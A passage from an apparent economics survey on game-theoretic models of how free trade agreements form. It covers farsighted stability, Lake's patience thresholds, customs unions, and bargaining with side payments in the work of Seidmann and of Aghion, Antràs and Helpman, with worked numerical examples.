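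When the tariff is close to zero, the result reverses. The farsighted stable set then consists of the four possible clubs of three, and free trade is not in it. Nakanishi derived a simple rule for this case. With *n* countries, a change in the network benefits a country if

(change in its own agreements) − 4/(2*n* + 1) × (change in the number of agreements in the world) > 0.

With *n* = 4, when the world moves from free trade to a club of three, each member loses one agreement and the world loses three. The sum is −1 + 12/9 = 1/3, which is positive, so the members prefer the club. With three countries, the same rule gives the same ranking of the six positions as in the profit example, even though these governments also take consumers and tariff revenue into account.

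At most two countries can act together, so the three club members need several moves to drop country 4. Country 1 cancels its agreements with 4 and then 3, and country 3 cancels with 2. Countries 1 and 3 then sign again. Finally, 2 and 3 sign with each other and drop 4 in the same move. Each country that acts earns more in the final club than at the point where it acts. If all three members could act together, they would drop country 4 in one move.

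Nakanishi found it ironic that free trade becomes harder to reach when tariffs are already close to zero. He also pointed out that if countries in his model could not cancel agreements, free trade would be attainable but would not be the only stable outcome. He suggested that the low-tariff result might change if governments chose their tariffs, since members would then lower them for outsiders. The endowment example, in which governments choose their tariffs, is consistent with this.

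### One agreement at a time

A third concept, pairwise farsighted stability, comes from Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009). It also considers chains of moves, but each step adds or removes only one agreement. A set of networks is pairwise farsightedly stable if the possibility of ending back in the set deters every move out of it, a farsighted chain leads into it from every network outside, and no proper subset of it meets the first two conditions.

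Zhang, Xue and Zu (2013), in *Farsighted free trade networks*, applied this to Goyal and Joshi's model in which governments choose tariffs. They found that free trade by itself is such a set. Farsighted countries can reach free trade from the empty network just by adding agreements, though from some other networks they may first have to cancel a few. With three countries, a short-sighted outsider in this model refuses to sign with an insider, but a farsighted one accepts the small loss because it will be better off under free trade.

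Zhang and colleagues also found that the stable set is not unique. Nakanishi, who discussed an earlier version of their work, noted that some of the other stable sets do not support free trade.

In the endowment example, free trade is the only pairwise farsightedly stable set, because a chain leads to it from every other network and none leads away from it. The profit example has several such sets, all of which include free trade. One consists of free trade and the three single agreements. Under Nakanishi's rules, A and B can leave free trade by dropping C together. When countries change one agreement at a time, either A or B has to drop C first. If A does, B becomes the hub with a payoff of 3.42 and has no reason to drop C too.

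## Sequential negotiation without side payments

Under farsighted stability, a country looks ahead to the end of a chain of moves, but the moves take no time. In the profit example, an insider earns 3.06. It is deterred from signing with the outsider because it could end up in free trade with 3.00, however long it would first earn 3.42 as the hub. But trade negotiations take years, and a government might accept slightly lower payoffs later in return for several years of higher ones. A sequential game can represent this choice because each move has a date and each country has a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next period's payoff.

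### Lake's rules

In Lake's game, outlined earlier, a period is the time it takes to negotiate one agreement, and agreements are permanent. In each period, A, then B, then C can propose an FTA or a three-country deal that leads straight to global free trade, or pass. The first offer that every recipient accepts ends the period. If no offer is accepted, the network does not change. Countries cannot pay one another to sign. Each period, every country receives the payoff from its current position in the network.

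Games without a last period can have many subgame-perfect equilibria, because players can punish one another for actions taken long ago. Lake therefore looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which a country's behaviour depends only on the current network, whose turn it is and what has been proposed.

This restriction makes the game easy to solve. In equilibrium, if a period passes without an agreement, the countries face the same network in the next period and act the same way, so the network never changes again. Since countries can only add agreements, the network can change at most three times. We can start with the hub-and-spoke network and work backward.

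### The patience threshold

The hub cannot stop the two spokes from signing with each other. In the profit example, signing raises each spoke's payoff from 2.70 to 3.00, so free trade always follows a hub-and-spoke network one period later.

Now suppose that A and B have the only agreement. Either can become the hub by signing with C, which accepts because a spoke earns more than an outsider. The insider that signs gets the hub's payoff for one period and the free-trade payoff in every period after that. If both insiders turn C away, they remain insiders for ever. An insider prefers to become the hub if

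hub + δ/(1 − δ) × free trade > 1/(1 − δ) × insider.

The factor 1/(1 − δ) is the value today of receiving 1 in this period and every later one, and δ/(1 − δ) is the value of receiving it from the next period onward. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ < (hub − insider)/(hub − free trade).

The numerator is the insider's immediate gain from its second agreement, and the denominator is its loss from concession diversion when the spokes sign. If free trade is at least as good as being an insider, the ratio is 1 or more, and an insider signs no matter how patient it is. The threshold can fall below 1 only if there is an exclusion incentive.

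Lake credits Mukunoki and Tachi (2006) with identifying the same trade-off. According to *Preferential trade agreements as building or stumbling blocs?* (Lake 2011), which presents an earlier version of his model, they showed that when countries are identical, the prospect of a hub-and-spoke network followed by an agreement between the spokes makes free trade easier to reach. Their model did not include the option of a three-country agreement, so they could not test whether free trade would have come about without FTAs.

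In the profit example, the insider gains 0.36 for one period and then loses 0.06 in every later one. The later losses have a present value of 0.06 × δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 0.36 when δ is below 6/7, or about 0.857. For a general tariff τ, the hub earns 4τ(1 − τ) more than an insider and 2τ(2 + τ) more than a country in free trade. The threshold is the ratio of these two differences, 2(1 − τ)/(2 + τ). Lake's 2011 version of the model gives the same formula.

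### Three outcomes in the profit example

Before any agreement exists, the countries know how any first agreement would develop. The equilibrium in Lake's model then depends on δ.

| Discount factor | Network | Payoffs of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | A–C, then A as hub, then free trade | 3.06, 2.42, 3.06, then 3.42, 2.70, 2.70, then 3.00 each |
| Between 0.2 and 6/7 | free trade at once | 3.00 each |
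| Above 6/7 | one agreement for ever, A–B or A–C | 3.06 for the two members, 2.42 for the other |

The partner that will not become the hub determines the boundary at 0.2. Compared with immediate free trade, it earns 0.06 more in the first period as an insider and 0.30 less in the second as a spoke. It accepts this only if 0.06 > 0.30δ, or δ < 0.2.

In this impatient case, A is willing to sign with either country, but B would refuse because, if A's offer fails, B expects to sign with C on its own turn and become the hub. A therefore offers the agreement to C, which has the last turn and cannot expect to be the hub. B is left outside the agreement because of its better bargaining position, and it receives the lowest payoff in the first period.

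In the middle range, nobody will agree to become a spoke. C would propose the three-country deal on its turn, and A and B would accept it, because the alternative is to get 2.72 instead of 3.00 for another period. B and C can therefore refuse any FTA that A offers, and A proposes the three-country deal straight away. (Lake's formal statement of the result misprints the upper boundary of the impatient case as the higher threshold, but his proof has the right one.)

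The middle range narrows as the tariff τ increases, because its lower boundary, 3τ/(2 − 5τ), rises and its upper boundary falls. The boundaries meet at a tariff of about 0.22. At higher tariffs, countries either reach free trade through a hub or stop at one agreement.

Above 6/7, A and its partner can each do no better than remain insiders forever, so they turn the third country away and reject the three-country deal. Total world profit stays at 8.54 instead of rising to 9.00.

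To test whether FTAs cause this, Lake solves the game again with only the three-country deal allowed. Each country then chooses between 2.72 and 3.00, so free trade follows at once at any δ. He also shows that the result holds if two countries can cut their tariffs together on MFN terms, as long as each country prefers free trade to being a member of such a deal. Among identical countries, FTAs therefore prevent free trade if governments are patient enough, and never make it possible where it would otherwise fail.

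Lake points out that δ depends on how long negotiations take. If a government weights next year's payoff by β and an agreement takes *T* years to negotiate, then δ is β to the power *T*. With six years of negotiation, δ exceeds the threshold of 6/7 only if the government discounts the future by less than about 2.6 percent a year. With three years, the limit is about 5.3 percent. Slow negotiations therefore favor free trade in this model, because the hub benefits from its position for longer. At a tariff of 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.61, so a government that discounts by 8 percent a year would exclude the third country even if each agreement took six years.

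### Expectations and the order of proposals

The permanent agreement also depends on what each insider expects of the other. In Lake's equilibrium, A turns C away and expects B to do the same. Suppose instead that A expects B to sign with C at the first opportunity. A would then become a spoke and earn 2.70, so it does better to sign with C first and earn 3.42. B has reason to sign with C whenever A has not, because it expects A to sign in the next period.

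These expectations are mutually consistent at any δ, so the game has a second Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a single agreement always grows into free trade. Lake's proof does not consider this equilibrium because it values the insiders' current position as if it were permanent. If the countries expect such a race from the start and δ is above 0.2, the prospective spokes refuse to sign any FTA, and all three countries go straight to free trade.

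When δ is above 6/7, both insiders, including the winner, would be better off without the race. They can talk to each other, so it seems reasonable to expect them to agree to hold back, though without a binding promise each must trust the other not to move first.

Lake's 2011 paper is largely about this commitment problem. If each insider has an even chance of becoming the hub or a spoke, its expected payoff for that period is (3.42 + 2.70)/2 = 3.06, the same as it earns as an insider. Afterwards it earns 3.00 instead of 3.06. Two insiders would therefore gain from a binding promise to exclude C at any δ above zero, even when each would break an informal one.

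Some negotiations look like a race. Canada and the United States already had a trade agreement when Canada opened negotiations with Colombia in 2002. The United States began its own in 2004 and signed in 2006, two years before Canada did. In Lake's interpretation, the United States would have preferred to keep things as they were but did not want to become a spoke. The dates fit this account but don't rule out other reasons for the American decision.

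When two countries receive the three-country offer at the same time, each might refuse because it expects the other to refuse, since one acceptance alone achieves nothing. Lake therefore also assumes that both accept if they prefer free trade to the current network. Without this assumption, the countries might never sign anything when only the three-country deal is available. The claim that the countries would have reached free trade if FTAs had been illegal therefore depends on the assumption, but the result of a single agreement above 6/7 does not.

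A third assumption breaks a tie. If B and C signed first, A would be the outsider with the first turn and would not care which of them became the hub. In the proof for the middle range, Lake assumes that A would choose B. If A chose C instead, C could expect to become the hub and would no longer propose the three-country deal. The countries would still reach free trade, but through one FTA and a hub.

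The order of proposals matters less. When countries are identical, changing the order only changes which country ends up in which position. In the 2011 version, which has no fixed order, Lake models the negotiations within each period as a simultaneous game among groups of countries and solves it with a version of the largest consistent set. The threshold for exclusion is the same, and below it every sequence of FTAs that leads to free trade is an equilibrium.

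Patient insiders would also stop without the limit of one agreement per period. If A could sign with both B and C in the same period, it would get 3.42 once and 3.00 in every later period, whereas a single agreement gives it 3.06 in every period. As before, A prefers the single agreement if δ is above 6/7.

### Customs unions as a binding promise

Members of a customs union cannot sign separate agreements with the outsider, so each insider has the assurance that it lacks under a free trade agreement. *Why don't more countries form Customs Unions instead of Free Trade Agreements?* (Lake, 2016) presents a companion model in which countries choose between the two kinds of agreement. The order of proposals is fixed, and agreements are binding as before. A two-country union can admit the third country only if all three agree.

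In the profit example, members of a union and members of an FTA earn the same 3.06 in the first period. A country that expects to become the hub prefers the FTA if the 0.36 it gains in the second period outweighs the 0.06 it loses in every later period, which is again the case when δ is below 6/7. Its partner, which would become a spoke, always prefers the union.

Lake finds that identical countries can then have two equilibria. Suppose that δ is below 6/7 and A offers C an FTA. C's answer depends on what it expects B to do next:

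- **B would offer C a union.** C refuses the FTA, since it can have 3.06 for ever. A has to offer a union too, and two countries exclude the third permanently.
- **B would offer A a union.** C would be left outside with 2.42, so it accepts the FTA. A becomes the hub, and free trade follows.

B is indifferent between A and C as a partner, so both expectations are reasonable. If the countries differ even slightly, B prefers the more attractive partner. If that partner moves first, C cannot credibly threaten to wait for a union. In Lake's model with small differences, countries sign FTAs exactly when the first proposer prefers them to a union.

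Lake gives this freedom to sign further agreements as a reason FTAs are much more common than customs unions. He mentions complaints that the common tariff of MERCOSUR, a South American customs union, kept Uruguay from signing an agreement with the United States.

In the profit example with identical countries, allowing customs unions hinders free trade. When countries can form only FTAs or the three-country deal, they fail to reach free trade in Lake's equilibrium only if their discount factor δ is above 6/7. When customs unions are allowed and there is no three-country deal at the start, two countries may exclude the third at any δ.

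In Lake's models where union members want to exclude the outsider, some country always blocks three-country talks, even if they come first, because it expects to gain more as a union member or as the hub.

### The endowment example and tariff ceilings

In the endowment example, the insider's threshold is (41.95 − 12.14)/(41.95 − 20.83), or about 1.41, so no insider is patient enough to refuse to become the hub. The outsider is the obstacle, because its payoff would fall from 11.88 to 7.52 if it became a spoke.

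Under Lake's rules, the outsider's reluctance cannot stop free trade, because any country can propose the three-country deal. If a single agreement were about to become permanent, the country with the last turn could propose free trade, which would raise each insider's payoff from 12.14 to 20.83 and the outsider's from 11.88 to 20.83. All three would accept. The countries therefore reach free trade at every δ, and in at least one equilibrium they do so in the first period.

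The outcome changes if an FTA can expand only through one bilateral deal at a time, as in the model of Lake and colleagues. The outsider must then accept a loss of 4.36 for one period in return for a gain of 8.95 in every later one. It signs if

δ > (outsider − spoke)/(free trade − spoke) = 4.36/13.31,

which is about 0.33. A less patient outsider stays out, and the first agreement is the last. Here free trade requires patience, whereas in the profit example too much patience prevents it.

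Lake and colleagues use this model, with production costs that rise with output, to study the effects of multilateral negotiations that gradually lower the ceiling on every country's tariffs. The endowment example shows the same pattern. In the table, countries can sign only bilateral FTAs.

| Ceiling on tariffs | Who may block expansion | Free trade follows if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or higher | outsider | δ is above 0.33 |
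| 0.20 | outsider | δ is above 0.24 |
| 0.15 | insiders | δ is below 0.99 |
| 0.10 | insiders | δ is below 0.76 |
| 0.05 | insiders | δ is below 0.62 |

Lowering the ceiling at first makes staying out less attractive, so less patient outsiders are willing to sign. Below a ceiling of about 0.152, the insiders have an incentive to exclude outsiders, and their threshold falls to 1/2 as the ceiling approaches zero.

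Multilateral tariff cuts can therefore help FTAs expand and later stop their expansion. This reversal does not appear under the coalition-proof test, which leaves out what the spokes would do once an insider became the hub.

Lower tariffs have the opposite effect in the profit example, where the threshold rises towards 1 as the tariff falls to zero. The insider's advantage over free trade in that example is 6τ², which shrinks much faster than the hub's advantage of 4τ + 2τ². In the endowment example, when the ceiling *b* is low enough to bind all three countries, the insider's advantage is (2*b* − 9*b*²)/18 and the hub's is (4*b* + 2*b*²)/18. Both shrink roughly in proportion to the ceiling, so the insider's advantage remains about half as large as the hub's. Whether successful tariff negotiations make exclusive agreements more durable thus depends on the trade model, even when countries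 are identical and bargain by the same rules.

Countries in the endowment example may also prefer a customs union to an FTA, but for a different reason than in the profit example. By setting their tariff together, union members gain 18.75 instead of 12.14. They do not want to exclude the outsider, so the union expands to free trade in the next period.

An FTA member that becomes the hub earns 21.12 more in that period than a union member does. The future hub therefore prefers an FTA if 21.12δ exceeds 6.61, or δ is above about 0.31. Lake notes that when δ is between 0.313 and 0.328, the insider would like to become the hub but the outsider is not patient enough to become a spoke.

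If three-country talks are possible at the start, the future hub agrees to them only if δ is below 0.41. Otherwise it prefers to lose 8.69 for one period as an insider and then gain 21.12 for one period as the hub. The world reaches free trade in both cases, but two periods later when the future hub is more patient.

Lake and colleagues also let countries choose between FTAs and customs unions under tariff ceilings. When the ceiling is low enough that union members want to exclude the outsider, a union can prevent free trade that FTAs would have brought about, but never the reverse.

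### Unequal markets and political motives

Differences in market size affect both the three-country deal and the insiders' patience threshold. In Lake's version of the profit example with unequal markets, the largest country rejects the three-country deal if its market size exceeds the combined size of the other two minus three times the tariff. With a tariff of 0.1 and two partners of size 1, it rejects the deal if its own size exceeds 1.7.

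Signing FTAs one at a time can lead to free trade when a single deal could not. Suppose three countries have sizes 1.8, 1 and 1. The large country vetoes a three-country deal, but with sequential FTAs it earns extra profit, first as an insider and then as the hub. The countries end up in free trade when δ is below about 0.62. Left to itself, the large country would stop at one agreement for any δ above about 0.48. Between these values, however, its smaller partner wants to become the hub, so the large country signs with the third country before its partner can, to avoid becoming a spoke.

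FTAs do more harm when two countries are large and one is small than when all three are the same size. Suppose the sizes are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. All three would accept the three-country deal, but the two large countries have valuable access to each other's markets to protect and little to gain from the small one, so their threshold falls from 6/7 to 1/2. Lake found the same contrast in several trade models when countries differ enough, including some in which governments maximise national welfare.

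Political motives can also change the threshold. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists two 2024 papers on the subject by Eric Conglin Chi and Halis Murat Yildiz, one on the dynamic formation of preferential agreements and the other on the prospects for multilateral free trade.

Such motives also matter in the profit example, with the tariff still fixed and the countries identical. If governments count consumer surplus and tariff revenue as well as profit, the threshold at a tariff of 0.1 rises from 0.857 to 0.893, so they are slightly less likely to stop at one agreement.

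At a tariff of 0.05, the effect is reversed, with a threshold of 0.93 for governments that care only about profit and 0.82 for those that maximise national welfare. An insider collects tariff revenue on the outsider's goods, but its consumers pay more than under free trade. Below a tariff of about 0.087, the revenue exceeds the consumers' loss, so a welfare-maximising government has more reason to exclude the outsider than one that cares only about profit. Above that tariff, the loss exceeds the revenue, so the welfare-maximising government has less reason to do so.

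## Sequential bargaining with side payments

In Lake's game, two patient insiders can exclude the third country forever because no one can pay them to admit it. In the profit example, free trade would lower each insider's profit by 0.06 but raise the outsider's by 0.58, from 2.42 to 3.00. With side payments, the outsider could compensate both insiders and keep most of its gain.

This works from any network short of free trade in either example, because free trade gives the largest world total. Whoever makes the next proposal can offer each other country what it would get by refusing, and keep the rest. The exclusion incentive no longer blocks free trade. Countries instead bargain over how much each gets, which depends on the agreements they sign on the way to free trade.

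### Bargaining when anyone can propose

Seidmann (2006), in *Preferential Trading Arrangements as Strategic Positioning*, modelled this bargaining among three identical countries. The rules are as follows.

1. In the first period, chance picks one country to make a proposal, and each country is equally likely to be picked.
2. The proposer offers a bilateral FTA, a customs union or a three-country deal. The offer includes a payment to or from each recipient in every later period.
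3. If every recipient accepts, the network changes, and chance picks the next proposer. If one refuses, the network stays as it is for that period, and the country that refused proposes next.
4. Agreements are binding. A member of an FTA can sign with the outsider alone, but a customs union can grow only if all three countries agree.

Under the third rule, a recipient accepts an offer that gives it at least as much as it would get by waiting one period and making its own proposal. If countries are patient, they lose little by waiting, so the proposer has almost no advantage. Like Lake, Seidmann looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium.

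To compare models, Seidmann sets each country's payoff to 0 without agreements and 1 under free trade, so the world total under free trade is 3. The two examples then look like this.

| Position | Endowment example, FTAs | Endowment example, customs union | Profit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider (*v*) | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| Outsider (*w*) | 0.57 | −1.08 | −1.07 |
| Hub | 2.01 | not possible | 2.50 |
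| Spoke | 0.36 | not possible | −0.07 |

In the profit example tariffs are fixed, so an FTA and a customs union of two countries give the same payoffs.

### Strategic positioning

Suppose that A and B have formed a customs union and C is outside. Moving to free trade would add 3 − 2*v* − *w* to the world total. Patient countries split this gain equally, because any of them can refuse an offer and make its own. Each member of the union then ends with

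*v* + (3 − 2*v* − *w*)/3 = 1 + (*v* − *w*)/3,

and the outsider ends with 1 − 2(*v* − *w*)/3. If the three countries had gone straight to free trade, each would have ended with about 1. Two patient countries therefore sign with each other first if insiders earn more than outsiders, and otherwise all three go straight to free trade. Seidmann calls this motive strategic positioning.

Two countries may sign an agreement that harms them both if it harms the third country more, because the gap between insiders and outsiders matters. Seidmann suggests that this may be why Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement despite losing tariff revenue. Other Latin American countries may have lost more, which would have strengthened Mexico's bargaining position in later negotiations with them. He also thinks that the European Union and MERCOSUR formed partly to bargain better with the United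 States.

Signing in two steps costs one period of free trade, so the countries must be patient enough to accept the delay. To find out how patient, let *P* be the total value of being the proposer when the plan is to form a union first. The partner accepts δ*P*, which is what it would get by refusing and proposing one period later. Together, the two countries earn 2*v* in the first period and 2 + 2(*v* − *w*)/3 in every later one, and the value of this stream equals *P* + δ*P*. If the proposer offered free trade at once, it would have to give δ*P* to both other countries and would keep 3/(1 − δ) − 2δ*P*. It prefers the union if

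(3 − 2δ)*v* − δ*w* > 3(1 − δ)(3 + 4δ)/(2(1 + 2δ)).

At δ = 0 this requires *v* > 3/2, which means two members together earn more than three countries do under free trade. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes *v* > *w*.

In the profit example, two countries form a customs union first if δ is above about 0.17. If they are very patient, each member ends with a profit of about 3.21 and the third country with 2.57, less than the 2.72 it had before any agreement. The third country still accepts the final deal because it would otherwise remain an outsider with 2.42.

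In the endowment example, two of the three identical countries form a customs union first if δ is above about 0.37. The two members end with gains of 34.58 each, and the third country ends with a loss of 6.67. Free trade gives each country the same gain before payments, so the difference comes entirely from the third country's payment to join.

If two countries in the endowment example could cut their tariffs together only on MFN terms, they would not want to go first. The third country would free ride on their cuts and gain more than they did, so it would enter the final negotiation in a stronger position than they would.

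In Seidmann's model, bilateral agreements can delay free trade but never prevent it. They never speed it up, because without them the three countries would reach free trade in the first period.

### The race to become the hub

An FTA protects its members less than a customs union does, because a member can sign another FTA without its partner's consent. Suppose A and B have an FTA and it is A's turn to propose. A would have to pay B to consent to a three-country deal, but it can sign an FTA with C without paying B.

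A then becomes the hub, and free trade follows one period later. The hub cannot stop the spokes from signing with each other, so when countries are patient its position is worth almost nothing, and each country can expect a payoff of about 1 from then on. A gains mainly from C, which pays it about (*v* − *w*)/2 in every later period because signing moves C from outsider to the same position as B.

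In the profit example, the hub ends with about 3.32, the other insider with 3.00, and the original outsider with 2.68. When A and B sign the first agreement, neither knows which of them will become the hub, so each expects an average of 3.16, less than the 3.21 each would get from a customs union. In the words of the 2009 journal version, insiders who compete to become the hub "dissipate the advantages of strategic positioning".

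Patient countries therefore choose a customs union over an FTA whenever the gap between insiders and outsiders is at least as large under the union. Both examples meet this condition, since the gap is the same for both agreements in the profit example and is 1.98 for a union and 0.01 for an FTA in the endowment example. When hubs earn more than spokes, patient countries choose FTAs, and a hub forms, only if the gap is more than a third larger for an FTA than for a union.

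Customs unions have a similar attraction in Lake's model, which has no side payments. But in the profit example, the union in Lake's model permanently excludes the third country, whereas in Seidmann's model the third country pays to join in the next period.

If countries can sign only FTAs, patient countries still sign a bilateral agreement first when insiders earn more than outsiders. A hub-and-spoke arrangement then follows, unless the hub earns less than the spokes and the gap is larger than the insiders' advantage over the outsider. In the profit example, two countries sign first and a hub-and-spoke arrangement follows if δ is above about 0.25.

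In the endowment example, this happens only if δ is above about 0.996. Insiders gain barely more than the outsider, so signing first improves the members' bargaining position by almost nothing, and even a short delay costs more than that. (The condition in Seidmann's appendix gives the hub's and spokes' payoffs the wrong sign, so these two figures come from solving the game again under the same rules.)

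### Losing from free trade

Macho-Stadler and Xue (2007), in *Winners and losers from the gradual formation of trading blocs*, reach a similar result with simpler bargaining. Countries propose in a fixed order, and the members of each new bloc split its gains equally. If three identical countries are impatient, they go straight to free trade. Otherwise, two of them form a bloc first and later admit the third.

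In an example from John Kennan and Raymond Riezman, three identical countries each start with a welfare of 79.77. Going straight to free trade would give each country 90.14. If two countries form a bloc before all three move to free trade, they end with 96.73 each and the third ends with 76.96, which is less than it had at the start. Two countries choose this route if δ is above about 0.19.

The third country can gain even if the other two admit it later. In Macho-Stadler and Xue's own trade model, firms compete on quantity and governments choose their tariffs. If buyers in each country demand 1 − *p* units at price *p* and production costs nothing, going straight to free trade raises each country's welfare by 0.049, while a country admitted later gains 0.014.

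*Barriers to Global Free Trade through Bilateral Agreements*, a paper in the *Review of International Economics*, describes the same trade-off in a game with randomly chosen proposers. Bilateral FTAs always lead to free trade when countries can make side payments, but not necessarily when they can't. With payments, however, welfare ends up more unequal than when all the countries are independent.

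### Blocs that cannot grow

Payments lead to free trade only if countries can enlarge their agreements. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies bargaining in which players can divide a coalition's payoff freely but cannot add members once it has formed. The outcome can be inefficient even if every merger would raise the merging players' joint payoff.

The profit example shows why. Suppose we keep Seidmann's rules but do not let a two-country bloc admit the third country. Two very patient countries can then get about 1.21 each forever by forming a bloc. A country that proposes free trade immediately must offer each of the others that much, which leaves it with only 0.57 of the total of 3. It does better by forming a bloc with one of them, which happens if δ is above about 0.31. In the endowment example, a member of a customs union gets only 0.90, so the three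 countries go straight to free trade.

Montero also compares rules for choosing the next proposer. If the next proposer is chosen at random, the current proposer tends to get a large share, because a country that refuses an offer may not get to make the next one. Recipients do better if the country that refused always proposes next. Seidmann reports that his main results are similar under either rule.

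### A vow to negotiate only with everyone

Until the early 1980s, the United States refused to negotiate bilateral trade agreements and supported multilateral rounds of tariff cuts under the GATT. Charles Kindleberger and Jagdish Bhagwati argued that this policy kept the multilateral system going. Seidmann noticed a gap in the argument, since the American policy did not stop other countries from signing agreements with one another.

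To study this, he considers only customs unions and supposes that bilateral talks can take place in any period, but three-country talks only every second period because they take longer to organise. One country, C, vows never to make or accept a bilateral offer. If the countries are patient and insiders earn more than outsiders, two of them form a union first without this vow, but with it all three agree to free trade in the first period, even though A and B could still form a union without C.

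Without the vow, every country can threaten to form a union with one of the others. A country that proposes free trade must therefore pay both of the others as much as they could get as union members, and it does better by forming a union itself. With the vow, C can no longer make this threat, so it will accept less. The payoffs that the three countries can insist on now add up to slightly less than the free-trade total, because forming a union first would waste some of the gains, so the country that proposes free trade can afford to pay the other two.

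C's vow makes it worse off. In the profit example, C ends with about 2.57, the same as a country that the others left out at first. Without the vow, it would have had the same chance as the others of being in the union, and an expected payoff of 3.00. A and B each get 3.21, as if they had formed their union.

This supports Kindleberger and Bhagwati's claim, but in Seidmann's model a country does not have to be large to play this role. The result also depends on the slower timetable for three-country talks. If these talks could take place in every period, C's vow would have no effect.

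Seidmann uses a similar argument to explain why countries do not form blocs that any outsider may join. If insiders earn more than outsiders, the outsider would join such a bloc without paying, and the members would lose the advantage of having signed first. If WTO rules required every bloc to be open to outsiders, patient countries in his model would go straight to free trade.

### A leader who chooses the route

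Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007), in *Negotiating free trade*, let only one country make offers. They have in mind the United States, which they see as having led trade negotiations since the Second World War. The leader chooses between two ways of negotiating.

- **Multilateral:** The leader makes a single offer of free trade, with payments, to both followers. If either refuses, no agreement forms.
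- **Sequential:** The leader first offers one follower an agreement and guarantees it a certain payoff, whatever happens next. If this follower refuses, the game ends with no agreements. If it accepts, the leader offers the other follower the chance to join. If the second follower refuses, it stays outside a two-country bloc.

The leader offers each follower just enough to make it accept. On the multilateral route, the leader must offer each follower its no-agreement payoff. On the sequential route, it must offer the first follower its no-agreement payoff and the second what it would get outside a bloc between the leader and the first follower. The leader therefore prefers the sequential route if a bloc would hurt the country left out, and the multilateral route if a bloc would help it. Aghion and colleagues call this effect on the outsider a coalition externality.

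The leader's payoffs in the two examples are as follows. The endowment figures are gains over having no agreements.

| | Multilateral | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Profit example | 9.00 − 2.72 − 2.72 = **3.56** | 9.00 − 2.72 − 2.42 = **3.86** |
| Endowment example, FTA first | 62.50 − 0 − 0 = **62.50** | 62.50 − 0 − 11.88 = **50.62** |
| Endowment example, customs union first | 62.50 − 0 − 0 = **62.50** | 62.50 − 0 + 22.50 = **85.00** |

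The leader chooses the sequential route in the profit example, where being left out lowers a country's profit. In the endowment example, it chooses the multilateral route if it can form only FTAs, because FTA members cut their tariffs on the outsider, and the leader must then pay the outsider more to join. If the members kept their tariffs on the outsider at 1/4, the outsider would lose 34.72, and the leader would earn 97.22 by bargaining with one country at a time.

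All three cases end in free trade. Aghion and colleagues prove that free trade always results if the three countries' joint payoff is larger under free trade than under no agreements or a single two-country bloc. They call this condition grand-coalition superadditivity.

The insiders' payoff does not affect the route in this game, but in Seidmann's it depends on the gap between insiders' and outsiders' payoffs, so the two models can predict different routes. In the endowment example with FTAs, a country left out of an FTA is better off than with no agreements, so the leader in Aghion and colleagues' game goes straight to free trade. But insiders earn slightly more than outsiders, so extremely patient countries in Seidmann's model sign an FTA first.

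The leader's freedom to choose the route can leave followers worse off. In the profit example, the sequential route gives one follower 2.72 and the other 2.42. If the leader were picked at random, each country's expected payoff would be 3.00 whatever the route. A rule allowing only multilateral talks would leave this expected payoff unchanged but guarantee every country at least 2.72. Aghion and colleagues point out that countries might prefer such a rule if they did not know who would lead.

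### When a refusal does not end the talks

The first follower's payoff depends heavily on the assumption that its refusal ends the game. Aghion and colleagues also consider a version in which the leader can turn to the other follower instead. In the profit example, the leader would do so, because it would get 6.12 − 2.72 = 3.40 from an FTA with the second follower and only 2.72 without any agreement. The first follower foresees that it would be left out with 2.42, so it accepts that amount from the start. Each follower then gets 2.42, and the leader keeps 4.16.

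In the endowment example with FTAs, the same change hurts the leader. The first follower can now refuse and wait for the other two to sign, which gives it 11.88, so the leader has to pay both followers that much. The leader's gain from the sequential route falls to 38.74, and it still chooses the multilateral route.

In this version, the leader may fail to reach free trade, but only if one follower would gain from being left out of a bloc and the other would lose. This cannot happen when countries are identical.

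In another version, the leader pays the first follower at once and cannot commit to bringing in the second. The first follower must judge whether the leader will want to enlarge the bloc later. In the profit example it will, because it can charge the newcomer 0.58 for joining, while its own profit falls from 3.06 to 3.00. In the endowment example, enlargement raises the leader's own gain and also earns it a payment. Both examples therefore reach free trade without any promise from the leader.

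### When free trade does not give the largest total

In this model, bilateral agreements can prevent free trade, or make it possible, only if free trade does not give the largest joint payoff. Free trade gives the largest joint payoff if markets are competitive, tariffs are the only distortion and governments maximise national welfare, but it may not if governments care mostly about particular industries. Aghion and colleagues construct two examples in which governments care only about the profits of one industry. The supply and demand functions in these examples imply the following payoffs for the leader.

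| Leader's payoff | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 7.50 | 2.12 |
| Free trade through one offer to both followers | 7.66 | 2.04 |
| Bloc with one follower only | **7.69** | 2.39 |
| Bloc with one follower, then free trade | 7.39 | **2.81** |

In the first example, the leader and one follower import the good, and the other follower exports it. The three countries' joint profit is 13.00 without agreements and 13.16 under free trade, but 13.46 if the two importers form a bloc. The leader therefore forms this bloc and stops. If the rules allowed only multilateral talks, the leader would choose free trade, so here the bloc is a stumbling block to free trade.

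In the second example, the leader imports the good and both followers export it. Free trade lowers the joint profit slightly, from 10.45 to 10.38, so the leader cannot pay both followers their no-agreement profits and still gain. But if it first forms a bloc with one exporter, the other exporter's profit falls from 7.17 to 6.40. The leader can then bring that country in for 6.40, which makes free trade worthwhile, so the bloc is a building block in this case.

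Bilateral agreements can also be stumbling blocks among identical countries. In the profit example, free trade gives the largest joint profit only if the tariff is low enough. At a tariff of 0.3, the leader gets 3.24 if it makes one offer to both followers, but 4.20 if it signs an agreement with one and stops there. A leader that can only enlarge its bloc stops at one partner if the tariff is between 4/17 (about 0.24) and 1/3. If it can also sign a separate FTA with each follower, it prefers to remain a hub if the tariff exceeds 2/11 (about 0.18).

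Aghion and colleagues assume that the leader knows the least each follower will accept. They mention an example in which the leader does not know this, and find that bilateral agreements may then be more likely to become stumbling blocks if being left out hurts a country.

### Are side payments realistic?

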